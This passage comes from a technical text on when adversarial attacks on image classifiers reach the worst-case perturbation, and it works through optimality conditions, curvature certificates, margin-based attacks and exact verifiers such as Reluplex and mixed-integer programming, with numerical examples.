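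On a loss with kinks, plain PGD can cycle as sign steps did on a smooth loss. Starting at 0.05 with a step size of 0.1, it alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. The earlier convergence proof does not apply because it requires the gradient to change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Li and colleagues note that if f is convex, as it is here, shrinking the steps at a suitable rate restores convergence.

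A short step along the gradient can still lower the loss. In an example adapted from theirs, L = −|δ₁| − 2|δ₂| and the starting point is (1, 0.001), where the gradient is (−1, −2). A plain gradient step of size 0.01 leads to (0.99, −0.019), and the loss falls from −1.002 to −1.028 because the step crosses the kink at δ₂ = 0.

### The best point of a piece is a corner

Inside a linear region, every unit's sum a is linear in δ, so a list of linear inequalities defines the region. An ℓ∞ or ℓ1 budget and the pixel range add more linear inequalities. The allowed part of the region is therefore a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. A linear function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so some corner is at least as good as any other point.

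The argument also covers convex functions, because their value at any point is at most a weighted average of their values at the corners. Within a region, both the cross-entropy and the margin over several wrong classes are convex in δ. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best point may lie on the curved surface of the ball rather than at a corner.

The best corner need not be a corner of the ball. Let the gain in margin be

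2δ₁ + δ₂ − 4·max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.1), with |δ₁| and |δ₂| at most 0.1.

The kink runs along the line δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.1 and cuts the square into a pentagon, where the gradient is (2, 1), and a triangle, where it is (−2, −3). The corners of the two pieces are:

| Corner | Piece | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1) | pentagon | −0.3 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | pentagon | 0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | pentagon | −0.1 |
| (0.1, 0) | both | 0.2 |
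| (0, 0.1) | both | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | triangle | −0.1 |

The maximum is at (0.1, 0), where the first pixel is at its upper limit and the second is unchanged. The smooth ℓ∞ rule, δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) wherever gᵢ is nonzero, fails there with either nearby gradient. The Clarke condition holds because the weighted average ¾(2, 1) + ¼(−2, −3) = (1, 0) satisfies the rule. Its first entry is positive, which requires the first pixel to be at its upper limit, and its second entry is zero, which allows the second pixel to take any value within its limits.

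Sign steps starting from the clean image do not reach this maximum. With a step of 0.04, the attack moves to (0.04, 0.04) and (0.08, 0.08) and then alternates between them, with gains of 0.12 and 0 respectively. The two entries of each gradient have the same sign, so the sign steps go straight across the kink. Plain gradient steps from either side also move along the kink towards (0.1, 0), so they zigzag towards the maximum.

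### Moving between pieces

Finding the best corner of one region takes a single linear programme, but there can be a huge number of regions. A network with 200 ReLU units has 2²⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, although many may never occur. A corner that is best in every region touching it is a local maximum, but a region further away may contain a higher one. Integer programming can search all regions by giving each unit a yes-or-no variable, but the computation can become infeasible for large networks.

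In December 2025, Tong and colleagues compared local searches that need less computation. SimplexWalk, from earlier work, solves a linear programme for the current region, moves slightly past the best point into a neighbouring region, and repeats. Their own method, perturbed projected gradient ascent (PPGA), takes plain PGD steps and records the best point so far. After a set number of improvements that are small relative to the current value, it restarts from the best point plus random noise. Methods for smooth problems often add noise when the gradient becomes small, but that signal isn't available here. A variant of PPGA calculates the distance along the gradient to the next region and lengthens steps that would cross too few regions.

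The test maximised a network's single output over a box, which has the same shape as an ℓ∞ budget. There were 36 network designs:

- 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs
- 2, 4, 6 or 8 hidden layers
- 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer

Each method ran for two hours on 20 networks of each design, 720 in all. Both versions of PPGA outperformed plain PGD overall, though PPGA's lead shrank at the largest width. The PPGA variant beat the basic version with 100 or 1,000 inputs and with 6 or 8 layers, but did worse with 2 layers. When Tong and colleagues pooled all input sizes and grouped the results by depth and width, SimplexWalk dominated in the three groups with the smallest depth and width. It also did better relative to the other methods when given more time, which fits the fact that its steps are slow but each gains more.

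In a separate run on one network with 1,000 inputs and six layers of 1,000 units, basic PPGA made poor progress at step sizes of 5 and 50, because gradients tend to be small in deep networks with small weights. The variant converged well at a step size of 5, but both methods did badly at a step size of 50,000.

Despite the paper's title, Tong and colleagues tested the methods on untrained networks with random initial weights, to match earlier studies. The ranking may differ for trained classifiers. They also scored each method against the best result among the four, so the test does not show how close any method came to the global maximum.

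### Using attacks to find ascent directions

An attack can also serve as a step in a larger search. In October 2025, Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, considered the problem of choosing an input x to maximise h(Φ(x)), where Φ(x) is the vector of network outputs and h is a smooth function of them. The gradient u = ∇h(Φ(x)) is a direction in which a small change of the outputs would raise h. They use an attack to look for a change d of the input, of size at most r, that moves the outputs in this direction. Their optimality condition says that no such change exists:

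u·[Φ(x + d) − Φ(x)] ≤ 0 for every allowed d with ‖d‖ ≤ r.

The condition uses the actual change in the outputs, so it needs no derivative of the network and can cover many linear regions at once. It gets stricter as r grows. If h is linear, such as the target's score minus the true class's score, the condition holds exactly when no allowed change within r raises h, so once r is large enough to reach every allowed input, any point that satisfies the condition is a global maximum.

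For a convex h, such as the cross-entropy, the condition is necessary at a maximum within radius r, by the gradient inequality. It can fail for a smooth h that is not convex, although Bouchet and Vidal call it necessary for any smooth h. For example, let h(y) = y₂ − y₁² and let the outputs be (d, d²/2) for a single input change d. Then h is −d²/2, which has its maximum at d = 0, but the condition fails there because u is (0, 1) and the inner product d²/2 is positive for every other d.

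Most attack algorithms are heuristics that can miss a successful change, so a failed attack does not prove that the condition holds. Bouchet and Vidal know of only one solver, α,β-CROWN, that is sure to find such a change if one exists, and it requires full access to a ReLU network. None of the solvers they list handles constraints on the input, so Bouchet and Vidal replace the constraints with a penalty, and the result may violate them.

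Even a perfect solver can return nothing when an improvement exists, if the success criterion is too narrow. With squared error, an attack succeeds only if the change in the outputs is closer to the unit vector u/‖u‖ than zero is. Bouchet and Vidal give an example in which the network returns its input unchanged, the goal is to maximise x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ x₁²/2, and the search starts at (0, 0) with radius 1. A successful change must be at a distance of less than 1 from (0, 1), and no allowed change is. Yet moving to (1/2, 1/8) is allowed and raises x₂ from 0 to 1/8. The constraint set is not convex, since moving only halfway to that point would violate the constraint.

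The hybrid method alternates an attack step with direct search, which tries points around the current one without using gradients. It was tested on three problems with five random seeds each and compared with direct search alone, attacks alone and two gradient methods.

In the first problem, the search adjusts the weights of a blend of 100 images so that the classifier ResNet18 gives the same output as for one chosen image. The known best solution puts nearly all the weight on that image. Attacks alone and both gradient methods stalled far from it, while direct search came close. The hybrid was slower at first but eventually beat direct search by several orders of magnitude. Its attack step succeeded about half the time, so the attack became useful again after direct search had moved the point.

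The second problem was to alter a map from the video game Warcraft so that a chosen path became better than the original best path. The attack step again succeeded about half the time. Attacks alone improved the result quickly but then stopped improving it, and the hybrid gave the best final result. The third problem was to set heating times and powers for 40 biodiesel reactors. The hybrid needed fewer network evaluations than direct search but took more time.

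## When is a stationary perturbation the global maximum of the loss?

A stationary perturbation is a global maximum of the loss L if L is concave in the perturbation, or equivalently if f = −L is convex, but a neural network's loss is rarely concave. Other assumptions can replace concavity, but they all restrict the loss throughout the feasible set, because the gradient at one point cannot rule out a higher loss elsewhere.

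### Losses that increase with a linear margin

Suppose the margin is linear in the perturbation, m(δ) = w·δ + b, and the loss is L = φ(m), where φ has a positive derivative. The earlier argument extends from logistic regression to every such loss. The loss gradient is a positive multiple of w, so a stationary δ has the largest margin in C and therefore the largest loss.

Under a budget ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε without pixel limits, the largest margin is

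b + ε‖w‖q.

For example, let w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, and suppose the true class leads by 0.4, so that b = −0.4. Under ℓ∞ the largest margin any perturbation within budget can reach is −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05. The attack reaches it and changes the label. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1 the largest margins are −0.08 and −0.1, so no perturbation within those budgets changes the label.

The derivative of φ has to be positive everywhere. The hinge loss max(0, 1 + m) fails this condition because it is flat for margins m below −1. With b = −1.2, the gradient of the loss is zero at the clean image, which is therefore stationary, but the worst ℓ∞ perturbation gives a margin of −0.75 and a loss of 0.25.

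With several wrong classes, each class j has its own linear margin, and the attacker maximises the overall margin by taking the largest of the values bⱼ + ε‖wⱼ‖q. The cross-entropy, however, sums contributions from all the wrong classes and can have stationary points that are not global maxima, as the earlier example with scores 0, δ and −δ showed.

### A curvature test under an ℓ2 budget

If the loss curves upwards only slightly, a large gradient at a stationary perturbation can prove that it is the worst case. Suppose no eigenvalue of the Hessian of L exceeds M ≥ 0 anywhere in the ball ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and let δ be a stationary perturbation on the sphere ‖δ‖₂ = ε. If

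‖g‖₂/ε ≥ M,

then δ is a global maximum of the loss over the ball.

To prove this, write λ = ‖g‖₂/ε. The ℓ2 stationarity rule gives g = λδ. Now subtract a quadratic from the loss:

h(v) = L(x + v) − (λ/2)‖v‖₂².

The subtraction lowers every eigenvalue of the Hessian by λ, so none of them is positive and h is concave. The gradient of h at δ is g − λδ = 0, so δ maximises h. For any v in the ball,

L(x + v) = h(v) + (λ/2)‖v‖₂² ≤ h(δ) + (λ/2)ε² = L(x + δ).

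If λ is strictly greater than M, h is strictly concave and δ is the only global maximum.

In the one-pixel example, L = δ² + 0.5δ with |δ| ≤ 1, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so M = 2. At δ = 1 the ratio ‖g‖₂/ε is 2.5, which is above M and proves that δ = 1 is the worst case. At δ = −1 the ratio is 1.5, which is below M, so the test fails. Both points passed the second-order test for a local maximum, which uses only derivatives at the point itself.

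A perturbation can fail this test and still be the global maximum. For L = δ − 0.1 cos 5δ on the same interval, the slope 1 + 0.5 sin 5δ is always positive, so δ = 1 is the global maximum. It fails the test because the slope there is only 0.52, while the second derivative reaches 2.5 elsewhere in the interval.

Whether a perturbation passes the test also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose the margin is m = 10δ with |δ| ≤ 1. If the loss is the margin itself, it has no curvature, so δ = 1 passes. If the loss is the cross-entropy log(1 + exp(10δ)), the gradient at δ = 1 is about 10, but the second derivative reaches 25 at δ = 0, so the same perturbation fails.

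### Certificates for smooth networks

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use this kind of argument both to find the worst perturbation and to prove that it is the worst. They pick one target class, take its margin m over the true class and replace the budget with a penalty:

maximise m(x + δ) − (η/2)(‖δ‖₂² − ε²), with η ≥ M.

Here M bounds the curvature of the margin over the whole input space. The penalised objective is concave, so gradient steps can find its maximum. Within the budget, the penalty term adds a non-negative amount to the margin, so this maximum is an upper bound on the largest margin. If the maximiser lies on the sphere, the penalty term is zero there, so the maximiser attains the bound and is the worst perturbation.

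The method searches for the right η by bisection, because a larger η moves the maximiser closer to the clean image. If the maximiser is still inside the ball at η = M, it may not be the worst case. The upper bound still holds, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation can give the target class a higher score than the true class.

To run the method one needs a value for M. With one hidden layer, the Hessian of the margin is

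Σᵢ aᵢσ″(zᵢ)wᵢwᵢᵀ,

where σ is the activation function, zᵢ is the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ contains the unit's input weights, and aᵢ is its output weight for the target minus its output weight for the true class. Only σ″(zᵢ) depends on the image, and for a sigmoid it lies between about −0.096 and 0.096. Replacing each coefficient aᵢσ″(zᵢ) with its largest possible value gives a fixed matrix, whose largest eigenvalue serves as M.

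For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi multiply bounds from layer to layer, which can greatly overestimate the curvature. They therefore keep the bound small by adding it to the training loss. The table shows their results for MNIST networks with 1,024 sigmoid units per hidden layer. The third column gives the share of images for which they proved they had found the worst perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last column gives the share for which they proved they had found the closest point on the decision boundary with the target class.

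| Network | Accuracy | Proven worst perturbation | Proven closest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, ordinary training | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 layers, curvature penalty | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 layers, ordinary training | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 layers, curvature penalty | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 layers, ordinary training | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 layers, curvature penalty | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

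(The layer count includes the output layer.)

The curvature penalty made every worst-case proof succeed but lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. For the ordinary networks, the bound on M may be far too high, so gradient attacks may still find the worst case even where the proof fails.

The last column depends on the same ratio at a different distance. Let δ be a point on the decision boundary with δ = g/λ, where g is the margin's gradient there and λ > 0. If λ ≥ M, the function ½‖v‖₂² − m(x + v)/λ is convex and has zero gradient at δ, so δ minimises it. For every successful v, m(x + v) ≥ 0, and therefore

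½‖v‖₂² ≥ ½‖v‖₂² − m(x + v)/λ ≥ ½‖δ‖₂².

The ratio λ is now ‖g‖₂ divided by the distance to the boundary. This distance is often well above 0.5. In similar networks with a lighter curvature penalty, even the certified lower bounds on the distance averaged 0.85 to 1.08. The longer distance probably explains why fewer of these proofs succeeded.

Singla and Feizi also tried bounding the curvature only near the image. This raised the average certified distance from 0.50 to 0.58 for the ordinary two-layer network, but a straightforward version brought no significant gain for deeper networks.

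### Fixing the penalty instead of the budget

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, had used the same concavity three years earlier, but with a fixed penalty. For a single image and the ℓ2 norm, their attacker maximises

L(x + δ) − (η/2)‖δ‖₂².

If the loss gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, this objective is strongly concave for every η above K. It then has a single stationary point δ_η, and gradient ascent converges to it geometrically.

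The point δ_η is also the worst perturbation within the budget ‖δ_η‖₂. Any v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖δ_η‖₂ has no larger a penalty than δ_η, so if it had a larger loss, it would also have a larger penalised objective, which is impossible because δ_η maximises that objective. However, the attacker chooses η, which then determines the budget. In the one-pixel example, δ_η = 0.5/(η − 2), so η = 7 gives a budget of 0.1 and η = 2.5 gives a budget of 1. In general, values of η above K may correspond only to small budgets, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees for small to moderate robustness.

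The penalised problem also gives an upper bound for any other budget ε:

largest loss within ε ≤ (η/2)ε² + maximum of L(x + δ) − (η/2)‖δ‖₂².

In the one-pixel example with ε = 1, setting η = 7 gives a bound of 3.525, well above the true value of 1.5. Setting η = 2.5 gives exactly 1.5.

Sinha and colleagues train against an attacker whose perturbations are limited on average over the whole data set, so the attacker can make larger changes to images where the loss rises fastest. They prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous, and recommend smooth activations. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

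### A version for ℓ∞

The same proof works for an ℓ∞ budget if one subtracts a different quadratic for each pixel. Suppose δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) for every pixel and no gᵢ is zero. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries |gᵢ|/ε. If D − ∇²L has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the box, then

h(v) = L(x + v) − ½vᵀDv

is concave and has zero gradient at δ, so δ maximises h. Since vᵀDv is also largest when every pixel is at its limit, δ maximises L.

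This test identifies the global maximum in the earlier two-pixel example, L = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 30δ₁δ₂ with ε = 0.1. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −30 elsewhere. At the stationary corner (0.1, −0.1), the gradient is (5, −2), so D has diagonal entries 50 and 20. The matrix D − ∇²L has determinant 50·20 − 30² = 100 and a positive diagonal, so both eigenvalues are positive and the corner is the global maximum. At the other stationary corner, (−0.1, 0.1), the diagonal entries of D are 10 and 40 and the determinant is −500, so the test fails.

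If the budget is small enough that no entry of the gradient changes sign or reaches zero anywhere in the box, the loss always rises as a pixel moves in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The one-step FGSM perturbation therefore maximises the loss over the box. In the two-pixel example, this condition holds for any ε below 1/30.

### An exact test for quadratic losses

When the loss is quadratic and the budget is an ℓ2 ball, a stationary perturbation is a global maximum if and only if it passes the curvature test. This is the trust-region problem, which optimisation methods solve to choose a step within a region where a quadratic approximation is treated as reliable. *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems* (2015) describes this exact characterisation as well known, and as surprising because the objective may be non-convex.

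Let A be the constant Hessian of L, and let δ be a stationary perturbation on the sphere, with g = λδ. Then δ is a global maximum if and only if λ is at least the largest eigenvalue of A. The earlier proof shows that the condition is sufficient. To see that it is also necessary, take any other point v on the sphere. Because v and δ have the same length, δ·(v − δ) = −½‖v − δ‖₂². The second-order expansion of a quadratic has no remainder, so

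L(x + v) − L(x + δ) = −½(v − δ)ᵀ(λI − A)(v − δ),

where I is the identity matrix. If A has an eigenvalue above λ, with eigenvector p, the line through δ in direction p usually meets the sphere at a second point, and the formula gives a higher loss there. If the line only touches the sphere at δ, a slightly tilted direction works instead. In the one-pixel example, starting from δ = −1, the second point is δ = 1, and the formula gives an increase of ½·2²·(2 − 1.5) = 1, which is correct.

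At an interior stationary point, the gradient is zero, and the point is a global maximum exactly when A has no positive eigenvalue.

For L = δ₁ + δ₂² with ε = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2. The point (1, 0) is stationary with λ = 1, which is less than 2, so it is not a global maximum. The points (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866) are stationary with λ = 2 and have a loss of 1.25, so both are global maxima.

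This example also shows how a search over penalties can miss the solution. For every η above 2, the penalised maximiser is (1/η, 0), less than halfway to the sphere. At η = 2, every point (0.5, t) is a maximiser, and the attacker has to pick the two on the sphere.

Limits on pixel values weaken the test. If the global maximum over the ball satisfies these limits, it is still the worst case. Otherwise, the worst allowed perturbation may fail the test. The 2015 paper studies this situation for a ball with an added linear constraint, where local optima that are not global can matter.

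Although a neural network's loss is not quadratic, the exact test can still bound the attacker's error when the Hessian changes slowly. If the Hessian changes by at most R times the distance moved, the quadratic approximation at the clean image is wrong by at most Rε³/6 within the ball. The perturbation that globally maximises the approximation therefore has a true loss within Rε³/3 of the highest loss in the ball.

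### When the loss is convex

If L is convex in the perturbation, the attacker minimises the concave function −L, and the loss can have many local maxima. One example is the cross-entropy with linear scores and several wrong classes. At least one global maximum lies at an extreme point of C, a point that is not strictly between two others in C.

The number of extreme points depends on the norm. The ℓ1 ball for a 784-pixel digit has 1,568 corners, one for each pixel and sign. If every pixel has room to change by ε in both directions, the attacker can compute the loss at every corner and find the worst case exactly. The attacker can't check every extreme point of the ℓ∞ ball, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or of the ℓ2 ball, where every point on the surface is extreme.

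A single linearised problem cannot show which extreme point is best, but one can test δ by looking at all the perturbations with the same loss. Strekalovsky and Hiriart-Urruty and Ledyaev (1996), in *A Note on the Characterization of the Global Maxima*, studied characterisations of global maxima for convex functions. One condition of this level-set type is as follows. Let L be convex and differentiable, and suppose some perturbation in C has a lower loss than δ. Then δ is a global maximum if and only if

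∇L(x + y)·(v − y) ≤ 0

for every v in C and every y in C with L(x + y) = L(x + δ). In other words, every feasible perturbation with the same loss as δ must also be stationary.

If δ is a global maximum, so is every y in C with the same loss, and all of them meet the first-order condition. For the converse, suppose some v in C has a higher loss than δ, and let u in C have a lower one. The loss equals L(x + δ) at some point y on the segment from u to v. Since u has a lower loss than y, the gradient inequality gives ∇L(x + y)·(u − y) < 0. From y, v lies in the opposite direction to u, so ∇L(x + y)·(v − y) > 0, and y violates the first-order condition.

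In the one-pixel example, the loss at δ = −1 is 0.5. The equation y² + 0.5y = 0.5 has one other solution, y = 0.5. The slope there is 1.5, so the loss rises towards v = 1, and δ = −1 is not the global maximum. At δ = 1 the loss is 1.5, and the only other point with this loss is −1.5, which is outside the interval. The condition holds, so δ = 1 is the global maximum.

Another exact test stays at δ but uses a range of tolerances. *New global optimality conditions for nonsmooth DC optimization problems* (2018) relates its own conditions to this kind of test. (DC stands for a difference of two convex functions.) For a tolerance c ≥ 0, consider every vector s such that

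L(x + v) ≥ L(x + δ) + s·(v − δ) − c for every v, including those outside C.

Let C be the set of allowed perturbations and L a convex loss. For each c ≥ 0, consider the vectors s that satisfy L(v) ≥ L(δ) + s·(v − δ) − c for every v. These vectors form the ε-subdifferential of L at δ, with c in place of ε. The perturbation δ is a global maximum of L over C exactly when, for every c ≥ 0, every such s satisfies s·(v − δ) ≤ c for all v in C. The case c = 0 is the ordinary first-order condition.

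To prove this, first suppose δ is a global maximum. The definition of s then gives s·(v − δ) ≤ c. If instead some v in C has a higher loss, take s to be the gradient at v and c = L(x + δ) − L(x + v) + s·(v − δ), which is non-negative because L is convex. Then s satisfies the definition for this c, but s·(v − δ) exceeds c by L(x + v) − L(x + δ). For δ = −1 and v = 1 in the one-pixel example, s is 2.5, c is 4 and the inner product is 5. No tolerance up to 1 gives a violation in this example, so checking only small tolerances would not distinguish δ = −1 from a global maximum.

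Neither test removes the difficulty in high dimensions. For an image with 784 pixels, the perturbations with the same loss as δ generally form a 783-dimensional surface. Checking the condition at one point on this surface only requires solving a linearised problem, but the condition must hold at every point. By the gradient inequality, a violation at a point y gives a perturbation v with a higher loss than δ, so finding a violation is as hard as finding a better perturbation. Even maximising a convex quadratic over a cube is NP-hard, because a special case is splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

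An attacker can still use the level-set condition to escape from a poor local maximum. The attacker samples perturbations with the same loss and solves the linearised problem at each. If one of them violates the condition, the attacker moves to the solution v of its linearised problem. Finding no violation in the sample does not prove that the current perturbation is the global maximum.

### When the stationarity equation has only one solution

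Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, approach the ℓ2 attack through the equation δ = F(δ), where

F(δ) = ε∇L(x + δ)/‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂.

Repeatedly applying F is the Frank–Wolfe attack with full steps. They use it to study catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks resists those attacks but fails against multi-step ones. They prove that

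‖F(δ) − F(0)‖₂ ≤ κ‖δ‖₂, with κ = 2εK/‖∇L(x)‖₂,

and conclude that the iteration converges if κ < 1. Here K bounds the absolute value of every Hessian eigenvalue in the ball.

This inequality alone does not justify the conclusion, because it compares F(δ) only with F(0), whereas the contraction theorem requires F to bring every pair of perturbations closer together. For example, a map that fixes every point of the sphere that lies within κε of F(0) satisfies the inequality at those points, since ‖δ − F(0)‖₂ ≤ κε = κ‖δ‖₂, but has infinitely many fixed points.

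A bound for pairs closes the gap. To derive one, compare two nonzero gradients a and b, where b is the shorter. Shrinking a to the length of b cannot move it further from b, so

‖a/‖a‖₂ − b/‖b‖₂‖₂ ≤ ‖a − b‖₂/‖b‖₂.

Within the ball, two gradients differ by at most K times the distance between the perturbations, and no gradient is shorter than ‖∇L(x)‖₂ − Kε. So F multiplies distances by at most

Kε/(‖∇L(x)‖₂ − Kε) = κ/(2 − κ),

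which is below 1 whenever κ is.

If κ < 1, F is therefore a contraction on the whole ball and has exactly one fixed point. The gradient is never zero in the ball, so every stationary perturbation is a fixed point of F. The global maximum exists and is stationary, so it is that fixed point. With κ = 0.5, each iteration reduces the distance to the maximum by at least a factor of three, and a single step from the clean image lands within ε/3 of it. This matters for Mehouachi and Jabari's training method, which takes only one step.

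The curvature test leads to the same conclusion. If κ < 1, the gradient on the sphere is longer than Kε, so every stationary perturbation there passes the test. Plain PGD with a step size below 2/K can converge only to stationary points, so it also reaches the worst case. The full assumptions are an ℓ2 budget without pixel limits, a loss with bounded curvature, and

ε < ‖∇L(x)‖₂/(2K).

A network with one hidden layer and sigmoid units can meet these conditions if the attacker maximises the margin of a single target class. For example, suppose two hidden units have input weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) and output weights 1 and −1 in the margin. Both units receive an input of 0 at the clean image. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.25, so the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), with length 0.707. The bound on σ″ gives K ≈ 0.385. For any budget below about 0.92, projected gradient ascent therefore converges to the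 global maximum.

The condition on ε can be stricter than necessary. In the one-pixel example, the clean gradient is 0.5 and K is 2, so κ < 1 requires ε < 0.125. But there is only one stationary perturbation for any ε below 0.25, and the curvature test identifies the worst case at every ε. The contraction argument does not cover ReLU networks whose gradients jump within the ball, because they have no finite K.

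Mehouachi and Jabari also assume that the loss is locally convex, to ensure that the maximum lies on the sphere. When κ < 1 this assumption is unnecessary, because the gradient is never zero inside the ball. They argue that training makes the loss convex near training images, since one of the two terms in the Hessian is never negative and the other shrinks as the errors shrink. With two classes and σ now the probability of the wrong class, these terms are

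∇²L = σ(1 − σ)∇m∇mᵀ + σ∇²m.

As σ falls, both terms shrink at the same rate. In directions perpendicular to ∇m the first term is zero, so however small the error is, the sign of the curvature there depends on the margin. The plots of the loss around training images support local convexity for the images shown, but the formula does not guarantee it.

They also use the fixed-point equation to explain GradAlign, a training method that encourages the gradient to keep its direction over a short step. If the gradient at F(0) points the same way as at the clean image, then F(0) is a fixed point and the attack converges in one step. Unless κ < 1, this fixed point may not be the worst case. For example, if L = 0.1δ + δ² − 0.3δ³ with |δ| ≤ 1, the slope is 0.1 at the clean image and 1.2 at δ = 1. The signs agree, so the attack stops at δ = 1 with a loss of 0.8, although the loss at δ = −1 is 1.2.

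## How far from the global maximum do attacks stop in practice?

An attack that ends with a positive margin has succeeded, even if a better perturbation exists. If it ends with a negative margin, either no allowed perturbation changes the label, or one does and the attack did not find it. Distinguishing these two cases requires knowing the global maximum of the margin.

### What the largest margin decides

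For each wrong class j, let m_j(δ) be the score of class j minus the score of the true class at the attacked input, and let

M = the maximum of m_j(δ) over all wrong classes j and all δ in C.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, shows that an untargeted adversarial example exists if M is positive and that none exists if M is negative, because a positive margin means a wrong label. The argument only compares scores, so it holds for any network.

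At M = 0 the highest-scoring wrong class ties with the true class, and the predicted label depends on how the software breaks ties. Robey's proposition includes this case as robust, but the proof covers only negative M. Liang and colleagues count a tie as a success for the attacker.

### How cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example

Suppose there are three classes, the first is the true one, and two allowed perturbations lead to these outputs:

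| Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Largest margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.92 | −0.29 | correct |
| (0.45, 0.54, 0.01) | 0.80 | 0.18 | wrong |

The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the most probable wrong class's probability to the true class's. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first perturbation, which fails. If no other perturbation has a higher loss, even a perfect solver returns this failed attack even though a successful one exists.

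Both losses lie between log 2 and log 3, the range in which cross-entropy does not determine whether the predicted label is correct. This range widens with the number of classes. Robey compares two outputs over K classes. The first spreads the probability almost evenly over all K classes, with the true class slightly ahead. The second splits it almost evenly between the true class and one rival, with the rival slightly ahead. With 1,000 classes, the first has a loss of about 6.9 and the second about 0.69, but only the second is a misclassification.

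Robey explains the problem by noting that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The bound holds because cross-entropy, in base-2 logarithms, is at least 1 whenever the predicted label is wrong. Minimising the bound in training limits the error, but maximising it in an attack may leave the error at 0.

### An attack on the margin

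Robey's attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs projected gradient ascent on the margin m_j separately for each wrong class j and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ten steps of BETA lowered the accuracy of a network trained with PGD to 43.64%, compared with 46.74% for ten steps of PGD. For a network trained with TRADES, the figures were 44.31% and 47.85% respectively.

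These figures are for the best checkpoint of each training run. At the last checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, BETA was slightly weaker than PGD, at 40.21% against 39.90%. BETA also runs once for each wrong class, while PGD runs only once in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

One-step attacks can stop much further from the global maximum. Robey trained another network on FGSM examples, and its last checkpoint had 94.22% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its 75.43% accuracy without any attack. Ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.49%, and BETA reduced it to 0.04%.

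Robey also ran 30 steps of BETA on nine leading models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared the results with AutoAttack, which uses up to 100 steps and five restarts. The models' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, so BETA was almost as strong. A targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on every model. This agreement is reassuring but does not prove that the attacks found every adversarial example, because BETA, Auto-PGD and three of AutoAttack's four component attacks follow gradients, and the fourth, a random search, is less effective than Auto-PGD.

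### Exact answers by satisfiability solving

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an allowed perturbation that changes the label or proves that none exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, a complete verifier that extends the simplex method for linear constraints to networks with ReLU units. Reluplex determined whether the network's equations, a limit on the size of δ and a target label could all be satisfied at once.

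Binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a smallest distance. The search starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit equal to the size of a successful perturbation from an ordinary attack. It tests the midpoint, moves one limit accordingly, and stops when the limits are less than 0.001 apart. This takes at most six tests when the upper limit starts at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.042. It can take thirteen when the upper limit starts at an ℓ1 distance of 7.5, and each test is slower because writing |t| as max(0, 2t) − t adds a ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels.

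### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the problem as a linear programme in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Let a be the input to a ReLU unit and y = max(0, a) its output, and suppose a lies between l and u over the whole feasible set, with l negative and u positive. The unit then becomes

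y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ uz, y ≤ a − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

If z = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0. If z = 1, the second and fourth force y = a. Each choice of the z variables therefore selects one activation pattern.

The bounds l and u determine how hard the search is. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs a, so neither case needs a variable z. On one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLU units and ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues showed that the bounds fixed the state of all but about 312 units per image. They computed quick bounds by interval arithmetic, which treats the inputs to each unit as independent, and solved linear programmes for tighter bounds only where the quick ones did not determine the unit's state.

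Loosening the bounds from l and u to −B and B, where B is the larger of −l and u, raised the average time per image on a smaller network from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

### Relaxation, then branch and bound

Allowing z to take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem an ordinary linear programme. The constraints on z then reduce to

y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

a straight line above the ReLU's graph. The relaxed problem allows everything the true one does and more, so its maximum is an upper bound on the largest margin. If this bound is negative, the image is robust. If it is positive, the question remains open.

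For example, suppose one pixel can change by at most 0.1 and the margin is

m(δ) = −0.12 + 2·max(0, δ) − 3·max(0, δ − 0.05).

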